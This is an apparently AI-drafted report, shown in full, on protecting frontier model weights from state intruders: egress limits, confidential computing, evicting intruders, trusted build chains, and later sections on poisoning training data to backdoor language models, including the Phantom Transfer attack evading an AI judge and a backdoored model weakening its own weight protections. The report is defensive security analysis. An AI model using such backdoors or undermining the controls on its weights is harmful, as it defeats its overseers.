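Someone in the discussion of *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day, which is also about the size of a frontier model. That averages 93 megabits per second, so a limit on outgoing data high enough to serve customers would let a thief copy the model in about a day. Another participant replied that a thief who used the whole allowance would shut down the service for a day, and someone would notice. This seems right, so the thief can use only the spare capacity that the lab keeps for busy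 periods, plus whatever can be hidden in normal answers.

Researchers have since worked on reducing both. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking whether the lab's model would really have produced each piece of outgoing text, which puts an upper bound on how much stolen data an intruder can hide in the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) covers ways to compress the text itself, so that the lab can set the limit lower. It suggests that the strongest model could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected zone, which would write the full reply. The paper argues that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes. The 2-terabyte model would still be 20 gigabytes after hundredfold compression, so a cap on the total would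 stop an intruder from taking all of it even where the speed limit failed.

The arithmetic holds only if the lab has found every way data can leave the network. A new enclave can start with one connection, but an old network has links to backup sites, other data centres, cloud services and the people who maintain the machines. An intruder could use any link that the lab forgot to limit. A person can also carry a 2-terabyte drive out in a pocket.

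A limit also doesn't help if the intruder can change it. If the limit is a router setting, an attacker with the right administrator account can raise it or exempt one destination. Redwood Research proposed cables that physically can't carry data above a certain rate, and several independent meters on different hardware, in a building with a single entrance where guards search everyone who leaves. A lab could add the cables and meters to an existing cluster. The single entrance is harder to add, and a lab that adds it too is building something close to an enclave.

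Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on outbound data around the systems that hold its weights. To set them up, the company had to trace how data left those systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very hard to copy the weights out undetected. It didn't say what speed the limits allow, so outsiders can't repeat the 18.5-day calculation for its models. The company also described the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case it needs them later.

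Even a perfect limit on outgoing data would not stop every attack. Algorithmic secrets are small enough to fit within it, and sabotage requires sending hardly any data out. An intruder could also run the model unsupervised on the lab's own servers, though Greenblatt thought this would probably be less damaging than a full theft of the weights.

### Keeping the weights from the server's own software

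Most of the measures so far leave the server itself as a weak point, which confidential computing is meant to fix. The lab sends the weights to the machine in encrypted form. A protected area of the processor measures the code it is about to run and signs the measurement. A separate key service releases the decryption key only if the measurement matches the approved one. The weights are then readable only inside the protected area. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system cannot read that area.

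This would stop the lab's intruder from reaching the weights through a compromised operating system or a dishonest technician at the company that owns the data centre. It would also make some firmware attacks much less useful, depending on which chip the attacker had altered. But the lab would then rely on the manufacturer's hardware and on the secret key that signs the statements. The protected area would still run approved code that leaks the weights, and backups kept elsewhere can also defeat the arrangement.

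Pattern Labs and Anthropic covered only the use of finished models, not training or the high-speed links that join many AI chips. A lab could therefore start with the machines that serve customers, some of which already have chips that support confidential computing, such as Nvidia's H100. The chips available in March 2026 still fell short of the SL5 draft standard, so confidential computing improves an existing network now but does not bring it up to that standard.

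Nearly all of these controls are hard to apply to training clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that common security standards are designed for data centres where most of the important traffic enters or leaves, whereas in a training cluster huge volumes move between machines inside it. Inspection tools may not keep up, and dividing the cluster into small zones would interrupt the traffic that training depends on. Anyone who spots suspicious activity must also decide whether to stop a run that costs a large sum each day. A new enclave would have the same problem, since its chips would have to exchange the same data.

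### Google and Microsoft rebuilt while people kept working

In late 2009, attackers stole intellectual property from Google in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said investigators attributed the campaign to the Chinese government. He described Google's security at the time as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". After the attack, Google redesigned access to its internal services under a project called BeyondCorp.

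Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, explained that connecting from the office network no longer gives an employee any special access. Google checks the person and the device at every request, not only at the first login, and encrypts the connection. It first had to correct its records of who worked there and which devices they had, because errors in those records lead to wrong access decisions. It moved small groups of users and services first, and allowed exceptions for difficult cases. Even the basics took several years. Walker presented BeyondCorp as a response to Aurora, but Tishbi and colleagues also gave more ordinary reasons, such as the growing number of employees who worked away from the office.

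BeyondCorp shows that a large company can change how it grants access across its whole network while staff keep working. It is less convincing as a model for protecting weights. Linwei Ding, who stole from Google long after the redesign, was an employee with a legitimate account. BeyondCorp also lets staff reach sensitive internal services over the internet from anywhere, which an enclave is meant to prevent. A lab might sensibly use BeyondCorp for most of the company and still want stricter controls around the weights.

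Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative is larger and more recent. It began after state-backed attackers exploited the company's weaknesses and reached US government data, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft reported in *Securing our future* (2025) that by April 2025 it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. No AI lab could match that, but a lab also has far less old software to fix.

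Microsoft gave its latest figures in July, in *Securing our future* (2026):

| Measure | Progress by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Public access removed | more than 732,000 resources |
| Unused applications shut down | 1.4 million |
| Credentials isolated across security boundaries | 98.7% |
| Build pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | 83% |

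The 1.4 million unused applications may be the most useful number for a lab, because it shows how much forgotten software can pile up on a network that nobody designed as a whole. The login figure is impressive, and the same rate at a lab with 5,000 user and device pairs would leave one or two exceptions. The result in the last row is weaker, because roughly one pipeline in six could still fetch packages from a source that Microsoft hadn't approved, and an attacker needs only one such pipeline to get into a build.

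Microsoft's summary of the same update, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives at their target, three close to it and twelve with significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). If it still has 28, the other ten are further behind.

These also measure how widely Microsoft has applied its controls. They don't show whether an intruder who was there at the start is still there, which depends on how well the company can find and evict one.

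A lab with six months before a training run can't copy either programme in full, but it can protect the weights before it has hardened the whole company. It can start with the few systems that hold the weights by deleting spare copies, requiring a second approver and limiting outgoing data. Better logins for the finance department can wait, as long as a compromised finance laptop can't be used to reach the weights in the meantime.

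## Can a state intruder be removed from a working network?

Defenders have removed state intruders from networks that were still in use, but it has often taken months, and outsiders can seldom confirm that the removal was complete. Security teams call this eviction, meaning the coordinated removal of an intruder and every known foothold, and hardening a network doesn't automatically include it.

### How an eviction works

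The most detailed public instructions for removing a state intruder followed the SolarWinds intrusions. In December 2020, investigators discovered malicious code hidden in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program that many organisations used to manage their networks. The US government later blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. At some victims, the intruders had moved from Orion to the login systems, and from there into Microsoft's cloud. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the US government's civilian networks. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) lists the steps for affected agencies to remove the intruders, in order.

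The defenders first work out how far the intruder could have reached. They list every password and key stored on a compromised server, then every system those credentials opened, then the credentials stored on those systems, and so on. If they can't confirm that all activity on these systems was innocent, they have to assume that the intruder holds the most powerful credentials on the server. They plan using phones and accounts outside the network because the intruder may be reading their regular email.

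Next they disconnect the whole network from the internet for three to five days. Implants may still be running, but they can't receive instructions, and the intruder can't log in to undo the repairs. CISA allows an organisation to take only the compromised machines and accounts offline if it can identify all of them. Few victims could be sure they had found them all, since an intruder with stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user.

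The defenders then reset the identity system, the central service that decides who can log in to what. On a Windows network, this service uses a secret key to sign the tickets that users present to other machines. An intruder who has copied the key can sign a ticket in anyone's name, including an administrator's, so changing people's passwords isn't enough. The defenders have to replace the key itself twice, because the service keeps the previous key as well as the current one. The second replacement has to wait until the first has reached every server, which can take a long time on a large network.

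In the meantime, they delete any malware they have found. They load clean software onto routers and other network devices, rebuild the machines the intruder altered, and only then change the remaining passwords and keys, so that no implant can record the new ones. They also cut the link between the office network and the cloud, cancel existing cloud sessions, and restart every server and workstation.

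After reconnecting, the defenders spend about 60 days tightening administrators' access. CISA also asks them to keep watching for the intruder's return for an extended period, because this intruder had shown "extreme patience". Managers also receive an estimate of the remaining risk, so CISA doesn't treat the end of the procedure as proof of success. In its announcement, CISA (2021) said only that the guidance would help "reduce the likelihood" of an intruder keeping a foothold.

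CISA says that if an intruder as capable as the SVR has taken over the identity system, fully rebuilding the environment is often the safest course. A lab that chose hardening to avoid a new build could therefore end up rebuilding its whole network, which is a larger job than setting up a small enclave for one model.

An AI lab would have to adapt these steps, because CISA wrote them for government offices that run on Windows and Microsoft's cloud. Training clusters mostly run Linux, and much of the access belongs to programs rather than people, so the lab would have many more keys to trace. A training run could in principle continue without the internet, though restarting the servers would send it back to its last checkpoint. Customers would lose access to the lab's models for most of a week unless the lab could show that the serving systems were clean.

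CISA has since tried to make the planning easier. Its *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a database of countermeasures called COUN7ER and a web application, Playbook-NG, that assembles them into a plan. CISA says the database has more than a hundred actions. Its associate director for threat hunting said that organisations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. According to CISA's *Rapid Remediation Playbooks at Your Fingertips*, users start with the attack techniques they have seen on their own network or know from intelligence reports. The tool should help a lab that has found an intruder and needs to act quickly, but it is less useful to a lab that only suspects one, because it can't plan for a foothold that nobody has noticed or thought of.

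### Why a partial removal warns the intruder

In CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), the cyber agencies of five countries warned against the natural reaction of blocking suspicious activity as soon as staff find it. If the defenders block the server that controls an implant, the intruder can easily set up another, and the defenders lose sight of the traffic they were following. If they reset the one password they know is compromised, the intruder uses a different one, creates a new account or forges an authentication ticket. An intruder who notices the response may also hide more carefully or do something destructive before leaving.

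NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from a dozen other countries co-signed, says that Chinese state hackers often break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has detected them. It advises defenders to find the full extent of the intruders' access where possible, then remove all of it at the same time. Even then, an intruder may respond to eviction from one network by hiding better on others.

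Removing an intruder requires a thorough search. At the US Office of Personnel Management in 2014, staff expelled one intruder but missed another, who stayed in the network.

Waiting is also risky, because the intruder can keep stealing while the defenders investigate. The agencies tell organisations to weigh this risk against the risk of alerting the intruder. The choice is particularly hard for an AI lab, because the intruder needs to copy the weights only once. If investigators found an intruder with a path to the weights, the lab would probably have to close that path immediately, even though this would reveal the investigation.

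This also exposes a problem with gradual hardening. Google and Microsoft introduced their new controls over several years, one group of users and systems at a time. That is a sensible way to change a large company, but to an intruder who is already inside it amounts to a long series of partial removals, most of them announced to staff in advance. Someone who reads in the company email that old passwords will stop working in March has until March to arrange another way in. A lab that wants to evict someone therefore needs a separate operation, planned in secret and carried out within days. (A hardening programme might give it some cover, because an intruder can't easily tell preparations for an eviction from ordinary upgrades.)

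### What happened in the known cases

The best-documented evictions ended in very different ways.

| Victim | Attempt at removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | Staff cut a compromised system's cable in 2024 | Intruder removed |
| German Bundestag | Four-day shutdown in August 2015, about three months after discovery | Intruder apparently removed |
| Microsoft | Email access closed in January 2024 | Intruder removed from email, then entered other systems |
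| US State Department | Email shut down in November 2014; intruders reportedly still there in February 2015 | Date of removal unknown; same service reportedly back in 2020 |
| AT&T, Verizon and other telecoms companies | Both companies said in December 2024 that their networks were secure | Unknown |

T-Mobile was one of many targets of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into telecoms networks to collect phone records and spy on senior US officials. The company's security chief, Jeff Simon, spent months looking for suspicious activity, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Simon and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. They had caught the intrusion before it spread widely, which is probably why this was enough.

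The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had a more serious intrusion. In spring 2015, hackers copied about 16 gigabytes of its data, according to press reports. German authorities later linked them to Russian military intelligence. Members and staff kept using the network until the summer recess, when technicians shut it down on 20 August and rebuilt parts of it. Russian hackers have since tried to get into German politicians' accounts with malicious emails, but there is no public evidence that any of the 2015 footholds survived. An AI lab has no summer recess, so it would have to schedule a break in its work for a similar rebuild.

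On 12 January 2024, Microsoft discovered that an SVR group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The group had got in about seven weeks earlier by guessing the password of an old test account. Microsoft told investors that it had closed the group's access to the email accounts on or about 13 January. In March it reported that the group was using secrets found in the stolen emails to get into, or try to get into, more of Microsoft's systems. The group had reached some source code and internal systems, and in February it had increased its use of one password-guessing method as much as tenfold.

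The intruders apparently no longer had a foothold in the email system, but they had taken passwords and keys that people had sent one another. An AI lab faces the same risk if its staff paste credentials into messages. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 could have taken passwords or keys from it, although nobody has reported that. An eviction plan therefore has to cover every secret the intruder may have read, as well as those stored on compromised machines.

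The State Department had the longest known struggle to remove intruders. It shut down its unclassified email system over a weekend in November 2014 to make repairs. Three months later The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the intruders were still there. Each time investigators found and blocked one of their tools, the intruders altered it slightly and tried again. Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the National Security Agency, later described a 24-hour fight on a government network in which the intruders opened a new control channel whenever the defenders cut the old one. The Washington Post identified the network as the State Department's.

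Public accounts don't establish when the State Department got the intruders out. Western governments have since linked the group to the SVR, and in December 2020 press reports named the department among the victims of the SolarWinds intrusions. If those reports were right, the same service had returned within six years by a different route. Even after a successful eviction, a victim can still face an adversary who has studied its network and wants to return.

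### What officials say about Salt Typhoon now

In most of the other Salt Typhoon cases, it is unknown whether the intruders were removed. The group breached at least nine major US telecoms and broadband providers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). The wider campaign dates from at least 2021, according to NSA, CISA and the FBI, so some intruders may have had years to establish themselves. They used well-known flaws, and the agencies hadn't seen them use a previously unknown one. Once inside, they often changed router settings, for example by adding their own addresses to the list of permitted connections or adding a login key. A scan for malicious programs wouldn't find these changes. In many cases investigators still don't know how the group first got in, which makes it hard to be sure that the route is closed.

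AT&T and Verizon hired the security firm Mandiant to assess their networks but haven't let Congress see the results. Senator Maria Cantwell complained about this in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Only weeks before the two companies declared their networks secure, US officials had said it was "impossible" to predict when the intruders would be fully evicted, according to a letter from Cantwell that the committee published.

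In mid-2025, FedScoop's *Salt Typhoon ‘largely contained’ in telecom networks* reported that Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, had called the intruders "largely contained" and "dormant". He said they were locked into their existing positions and still posed a threat. By that description, the intruders couldn't do much at the time but were still in the networks. At a later hearing on the breaches, Cantwell said the companies still hadn't proved that the hackers were out, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*.

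In February 2026, more than a year after AT&T and Verizon declared success, another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, said that the threat from the group was "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are ‘still very much ongoing’* (2026). That doesn't necessarily mean that the original footholds remain, since SC Media summarised the same speech as saying that defenders had successfully mitigated the intrusions while the group kept targeting vulnerable old systems. No public evidence showed whether AT&T or Verizon had removed every foothold.

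Leatherman told CyberScoop that intruders are so difficult to evict from telecoms networks because those who stay longer can create more ways to keep their access. If this plausible explanation is right, the length of an intrusion may be a better guide to a lab's chances of removing the intruder than the skill of its security team.

### Footholds that survive a wiped disk

Altered firmware survives a disk wipe and can change the newly installed operating system while loading it, so the intruder's code may be running again within seconds of the first start. A firmware update doesn't always help, because on many devices the old firmware installs the new version and can interfere with it.

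Defenders can compare a fingerprint of the device's software with the one its manufacturer publishes. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend doing this for the copy in storage and the copy running in memory. But a compromised device may give a false answer about its own software. The more reliable checks begin in a part of the hardware that an attacker can't rewrite, and many older devices don't have one. (Someone could also alter the firmware before delivery, in which case even a new machine would have the problem.)

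On 6 June 2023, the security company Barracuda told customers to replace any compromised Email Security Gateway, a device that screens incoming mail, whichever fixes they had installed. Hackers had been exploiting a flaw in the device since October 2022, and Barracuda had sent out a fix within days of finding the flaw in May. Barracuda said that about 5% of active devices showed signs of compromise. In August, the FBI went further, calling the fixes ineffective and advising customers to remove all affected devices.

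The known implants were in the device's ordinary software, so this wasn't a proven case of altered firmware. Replacing the device still made sense, because customers couldn't inspect a sealed device well enough to be sure it was clean. Mandiant, which investigated and suspected Chinese espionage, found that the hackers responded to the disclosure by installing new backdoors at some of their most valuable victims. One of these backdoors could be hidden in the saved settings, so a customer who copied the old settings to a replacement device risked infecting it too.

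The Cisco case did involve the code that runs when a device starts. In Emergency Directive 25-03, issued on 25 September 2025, CISA warned that hackers had altered the read-only memory of some Cisco firewalls, which let them keep their access through restarts and software upgrades. Federal agencies had until the end of the next day to copy the memory of their internet-facing devices and send it to CISA for analysis. If CISA found a compromise, the affected agency had to disconnect the firewall but leave it switched on to preserve evidence. Agencies also had to retire the models that Cisco was about to stop supporting. Cisco said it had seen hackers persist this way only on older models that lacked a hardware check of their start-up code.

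In both cases replacement was practical because the devices were fairly cheap and were at the edge of the network. A lab could also replace its firewalls, routers and administrators' computers. It couldn't easily replace many thousands of AI servers, so it would have to rely on checking their firmware.

### What a lab can infer from the record

These cases can't show how often eviction succeeds. A company that quietly finds and removes an intruder has little reason to announce it, so eviction looks harder than it is. Intruders who survive an eviction unnoticed are also missing from the record, which makes eviction look easier. Nobody knows which omission is larger. Even the successes in the table are provisional, since they count as successes only because nobody has found a remaining foothold.

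In all of these cases, the defenders knew they had an intruder. They had particular accounts, tools or machines to investigate, and could watch whether the activity stopped. A lab that hardens its network as a precaution may have none of this. It will probably remove some footholds by accident when it cancels old sessions, retires forgotten servers and reinstalls laptops, but a patient state intruder will probably have others. Hardening alone therefore seems unlikely to remove an undetected, well-established state intruder.

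A proper eviction should do much better, particularly if the lab goes offline, rebuilds its identity system and replaces its network devices. It may well work against an intruder who arrived last month and has reached only a few machines. It is less likely to work at a lab that has had weak security for years, because an intruder there could have had as long to prepare as the ones at the telecoms companies. Such a lab could do everything CISA recommends and still be unable to tell whether an intruder is waiting in its network.

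Letting the safety of new weights depend on that distinction would be risky. This gives the lab a reason to run its outbound data limits and confidential computing on newly installed equipment with separate administrators, even if everything else stays on the old network. An intruder whom the eviction missed would then find it harder to switch off these protections.

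## What software, data and credentials bring into a new enclave

A lab setting up a new enclave needs software, data and credentials, and nearly all of them are in the network it is trying to leave. If an intruder has altered any of this material, the lab's own staff will carry the intruder's foothold into the enclave and install it. An air gap doesn't prevent this problem, called inherited compromise, because staff bring the files in deliberately.

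A large training run needs roughly the following:

| What the run needs | How the enclave can get it |
|---|---|
| Accounts, passwords and keys | Create new ones |
| Operating systems, drivers, compilers and public libraries | Download them again from the publishers |
| Configuration | Rewrite it, or copy and check it line by line |
| The lab's own training code | Copy and review it |
| Public web data | Copy it, or spend months collecting it again |
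| Examples written by contractors | Copy them, or ask the suppliers for fresh copies |
| Checkpoints of earlier models | Copy them, or repeat the runs that produced them |

Connecting the enclave to the company's existing login system would spare staff a second account, but it would also let anyone who controls the old system create accounts in the new one. Staff can also bring in old keys by accident when they copy scripts and settings files that had keys pasted into them years ago. Copied settings can include changes that an intruder made, like those Salt Typhoon left in routers.

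The lab can't rewrite years of training code in six months, so it will have to copy most of it. It will probably want its earlier models too, even if the new one starts from random values, because labs use existing models to write training examples, grade answers and filter data.

### The clean source principle

The clean source principle, as Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* defines it, requires everything that a system's security depends on to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. Anyone who controls one of those dependencies can control the system.

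Suppose an administrator sets up a new server from an office laptop that an intruder controls through an implant. The laptop downloads the operating system installer, and the implant changes the file. The administrator checks the file before copying it to a USB stick, but the implant can fake the result because the check runs on the same laptop. After the installation, the administrator logs in to the server from the laptop and types a new password, which the implant records. The intruder can now get into the server through either the altered operating system or the stolen password. Every system that later relies on this server has the same problem, according to Petri's *Validate the Integrity of Installation Media*, a guide from an IT news site.

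The principle applies to everything a system depends on, directly or indirectly. Petri gives the example of a domain controller, the server that decides who can log in on a Windows network. An intruder on an administrator's workstation can take over the domain controller, so the workstation needs equal protection, as do its hardware and the disc or file that installed its operating system.

Some organisations try to stop a compromise from spreading by using a jump server, a well-protected machine that administrators must connect to before they can reach anything sensitive. This doesn't help if the administrator's own computer is compromised. Microsoft (2017) summed up the remedy as "secure the keyboard". An enclave therefore needs separate computers for its administrators that have never been part of the old network.

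*Secure Administrative Workstations* (Devore, 2016) recommends getting the same installer from different sources and comparing the files' hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes it. Petri suggests downloading the file on two devices that share neither a network nor an internet connection. Matching hashes are good evidence that nobody changed one of the copies on its way to the lab. They don't help if the publisher's official version is malicious, as in the SolarWinds attack, where every customer who downloaded a given infected Orion update got the same file with the company's valid signature.

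Companies also often install servers from a standard image, a copy of a configured system. An image from the old network would bring whatever was in it into the enclave. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, advises setting up a domain controller from basic Windows installation media or from a dedicated image-building environment that only the most trusted administrators run.

Microsoft treats a rigorous review of installation media and other supplied components as optional and, for most organisations, a lower priority than its other advice. It makes an exception for organisations facing highly sophisticated attackers, and these clearly include a lab trying to keep out a state.

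All this creates a lot of routine work. Devore warned that the tools and staff that maintain ordinary workstations can't also maintain these protected ones, and that without a plan the protected machines may go unmaintained. The same applies to an enclave. If the lab saves money by letting the old network's update server patch the new machines, an intruder on that server can use it to get into the enclave.

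### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Followed far enough, the chain of dependencies reaches the compiler, the program that translates source code written by people into instructions for a machine. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, used an award lecture to show why this is a problem. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built up the attack in steps:

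1. It is possible to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and reproduce that too.
2. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the existing version to compile the next one. A compiler can therefore retain information that its source no longer contains. In Thompson's example, a programmer teaches the compiler that the symbol "\v" stands for character number 11. After one compilation, the programmer can remove the 11 from the source, and later versions will still get it right.
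3. An attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
4. The attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this once, installs the result, and deletes both changes from the source.

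The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so reading it will never reveal the backdoor, but each new compiler still inherits the backdoor from the compiler that built it. Thompson noted that an attacker could plant a backdoor the same way in other programs that handle programs, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

Schneier writes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson tried the attack on an experimental victim, who didn't notice it even after examining the compiled programs, because the compiler had also tampered with the tool for examining them.

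Real attackers have used simpler versions of this method. In 2015, some Chinese developers downloaded Apple's programming tools from unofficial sites and got a copy that added malicious code to their iPhone apps. The malicious code didn't copy itself into later compilers, and developers who used Apple's own download were safe. Reviewing the training code therefore isn't enough if an AI lab's enclave compiles it with tools copied from the old network.

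### Three ways to check the tools

Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, is the best-known answer to Thompson. To check a compiler it doesn't trust, a lab first compiles that compiler's supposed source code with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though its instructions will differ because a different compiler produced them. The lab then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. Compilers that behave identically give identical output, so the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If it doesn't, either the suspect compiler contains something its source doesn't, or the lab has failed to reproduce the original build conditions.

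Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. To defeat the method, an attacker would have had to subvert the unrelated compiler too, and the defender can choose that compiler after the attack.

A match shows only that the source code accurately describes the program. Someone still has to read the source, which could be malicious. The method also requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, and it doesn't check the hardware. In a mailing-list discussion of the dissertation, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined broadly enough to include many of the other components in that chain. That helps with software,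 but chips are far harder to compare than files.

Reproducible builds extend the idea of matching outputs to ordinary programs. Developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, so that anyone with the same source and tools can produce an identical file. If three people build a program on separate machines and one result differs, they should investigate that machine. This is good protection against a compromised build server. But if all three use the same subverted compiler, or the source contains a backdoor, their builds will match and all be compromised. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in 2024, someone spent about two years earning the trust of a small project that much of Linux depends on, then hid a backdoor in its official releases. Rebuilding those releases on clean machines would have reproduced the backdoor.

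The third method, bootstrapping, avoids inheriting a compiler. Engineers start with a program so small that a person can check every byte, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler. In 2023, the developers of Guix, a Linux-based system, announced that they could build their software this way from a program of 357 bytes. They still had to trust the Linux kernel and some existing software used to run the process.

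All three checks are hard to apply to machine-learning software. Nvidia publishes some of its most important software, including the mathematical libraries and parts of the compiler for its chips, only in compiled form, so a lab has no source code to rebuild it from or check it against. PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, is open source, but most people install a ready-made version, and building it involves many other packages. A lab could sensibly apply the checks to its own code, its Linux systems and its ordinary compilers, and accept Nvidia's software as supplied. It would then be relying on Nvidia, but any lab that uses Nvidia's chips has to do that anyway.

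A lab could start making its builds reproducible on its existing network, before the enclave is built. The work takes time, most of it spent finding small differences between builds that turn out to be harmless.

### How SolarWinds rebuilt its build system

SolarWinds had to solve a version of this problem after its breach was discovered in 2020. The intruders had used a simpler method than Thompson's compiler. They had put malware on the company's build server. When the company started compiling Orion, the malware swapped one source file for an altered copy, then restored the original after the build finished. SolarWinds then signed the infected product, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it.

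SolarWinds replaced its signing certificates in early 2021 and described a new build system in 2022. The company now runs each build in a temporary environment and destroys it afterwards, so malware can't remain on a build server for months. It also builds the same software in parallel in separate environments and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter every build in the same way to avoid a mismatch. The system keeps a signed record of each step, so investigators can later trace where a file came from.

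This is a good model for the part of an enclave that compiles and signs code, especially because the SL5 draft requires all code that runs next to the weights to be signed. It is also a useful example for a lab that stays on its old network, because SolarWinds kept selling and maintaining its products throughout. However, most public information about the system comes from SolarWinds, and nobody outside the company can say how well it would withstand another determined attempt by the SVR. The parallel builds also start from the same source code, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a backdoor that an employee had put there. About eighteen months passed between the discovery of the breach and the announcement of the system, three times as long as the lab with the approaching training run has.

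A lab can't protect a trained model by building it twice and comparing the copies. Building a program twice costs very little, but training a frontier model twice would double one of the company's largest expenses. The copies probably wouldn't match anyway, because small differences in the order in which thousands of chips add numbers produce slightly different weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, calls for research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly. Until that works, a lab has no copy known to be correct to compare its weights with.

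A lab could at least keep records of each training step. Banerjee and Aarne say a full record might include the weights before and after the step, the batch of data, the random seed, the settings and several other values. They acknowledge that storage would be a serious bottleneck. For a 2-terabyte model, keeping only the weights from each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes.

### Poisoned data and altered checkpoints

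An attacker who can't reach the enclave may still influence what the model learns there through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data that teach the model a behaviour the attacker wants. Often this behaviour is a backdoor, where the model acts normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does something harmful. The poisoned files contain no malicious program for a virus scanner to find and can look like ordinary text.

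Outsiders can already do simple versions of this. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit that text to get past the model's safety guardrails.

Anthropic researchers found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and that the larger of these models didn't need more. Banerjee and Aarne used this result to estimate how effective a filter for poisoned documents would have to be. At about 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents come to roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to submit a thousand times as many, or about 287 million tokens. For a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is only 0.00029%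 of the data.

The calculation assumes that a result for fairly small models holds for one several hundred times larger. The main experiment used a very simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and subtler behaviour might take more examples. Still, a quarter of a million documents isn't many for a state that can publish freely on the web. A stricter filter also removes more harmless data, which makes the model worse.

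An intruder in the lab's old network could read the filter's code and write examples that pass it, or insert examples after the filter has run, so they wouldn't need a large number of examples. They could also reach the much smaller datasets that labs use after the main training run to shape a model's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think labs probably check this private data less carefully than web data. It would also be among the hardest material for the lab to recreate for an enclave.

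Inspecting training data may fail even when the lab knows what to look for. When researchers tested an attack called Phantom Transfer, they told an AI judge exactly how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it produced, but the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned samples. Other researchers have planted backdoors without including the trigger or the harmful behaviour in the training data; the model inferred both from related examples.

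Text written by the lab's older models can also pass their traits to a new model, even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it works only if both models come from the same base model. Training the new model from random weights should therefore prevent it, but a compromised older model could still write openly biased or flawed examples.

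If the lab continues training an old checkpoint instead, any backdoor already in it comes along. An intruder might also swap a genuine checkpoint for a poisoned one. Recording a signed hash when the training software saves each checkpoint makes a later swap easy to detect, provided the signing key is out of the intruder's reach. It doesn't help with a checkpoint that was already poisoned when the lab signed it. For years of old files with no trustworthy record of their hashes, it may be too late. (Crude damage is easier to spot. If someone adds random noise to the weights, the model's error rate jumps compared with the training logs.)

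Checkpoints can also contain ordinary malware. PyTorch traditionally saved them in a Python format called pickle, which can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Converting old checkpoints to a format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, removes this risk. The lab should convert them on an isolated machine that it can wipe afterwards, because converting a file requires opening it.

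It is less clear how much a state would gain from poisoning a model inside an enclave, because the state would still have to get the weights out, and a backdoor doesn't provide a network connection. Poisoning seems better suited to sabotage, such as making the model quietly do worse research. It becomes more dangerous as labs let their models write and review code, since a model with a backdoor could weaken the software that protects its own weights. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that such attacks could become catastrophic only with AI much more capable than the models available when it was written. A lab that builds an enclave to automate its own research is planning for AI roughly that capable.

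### What screening can do

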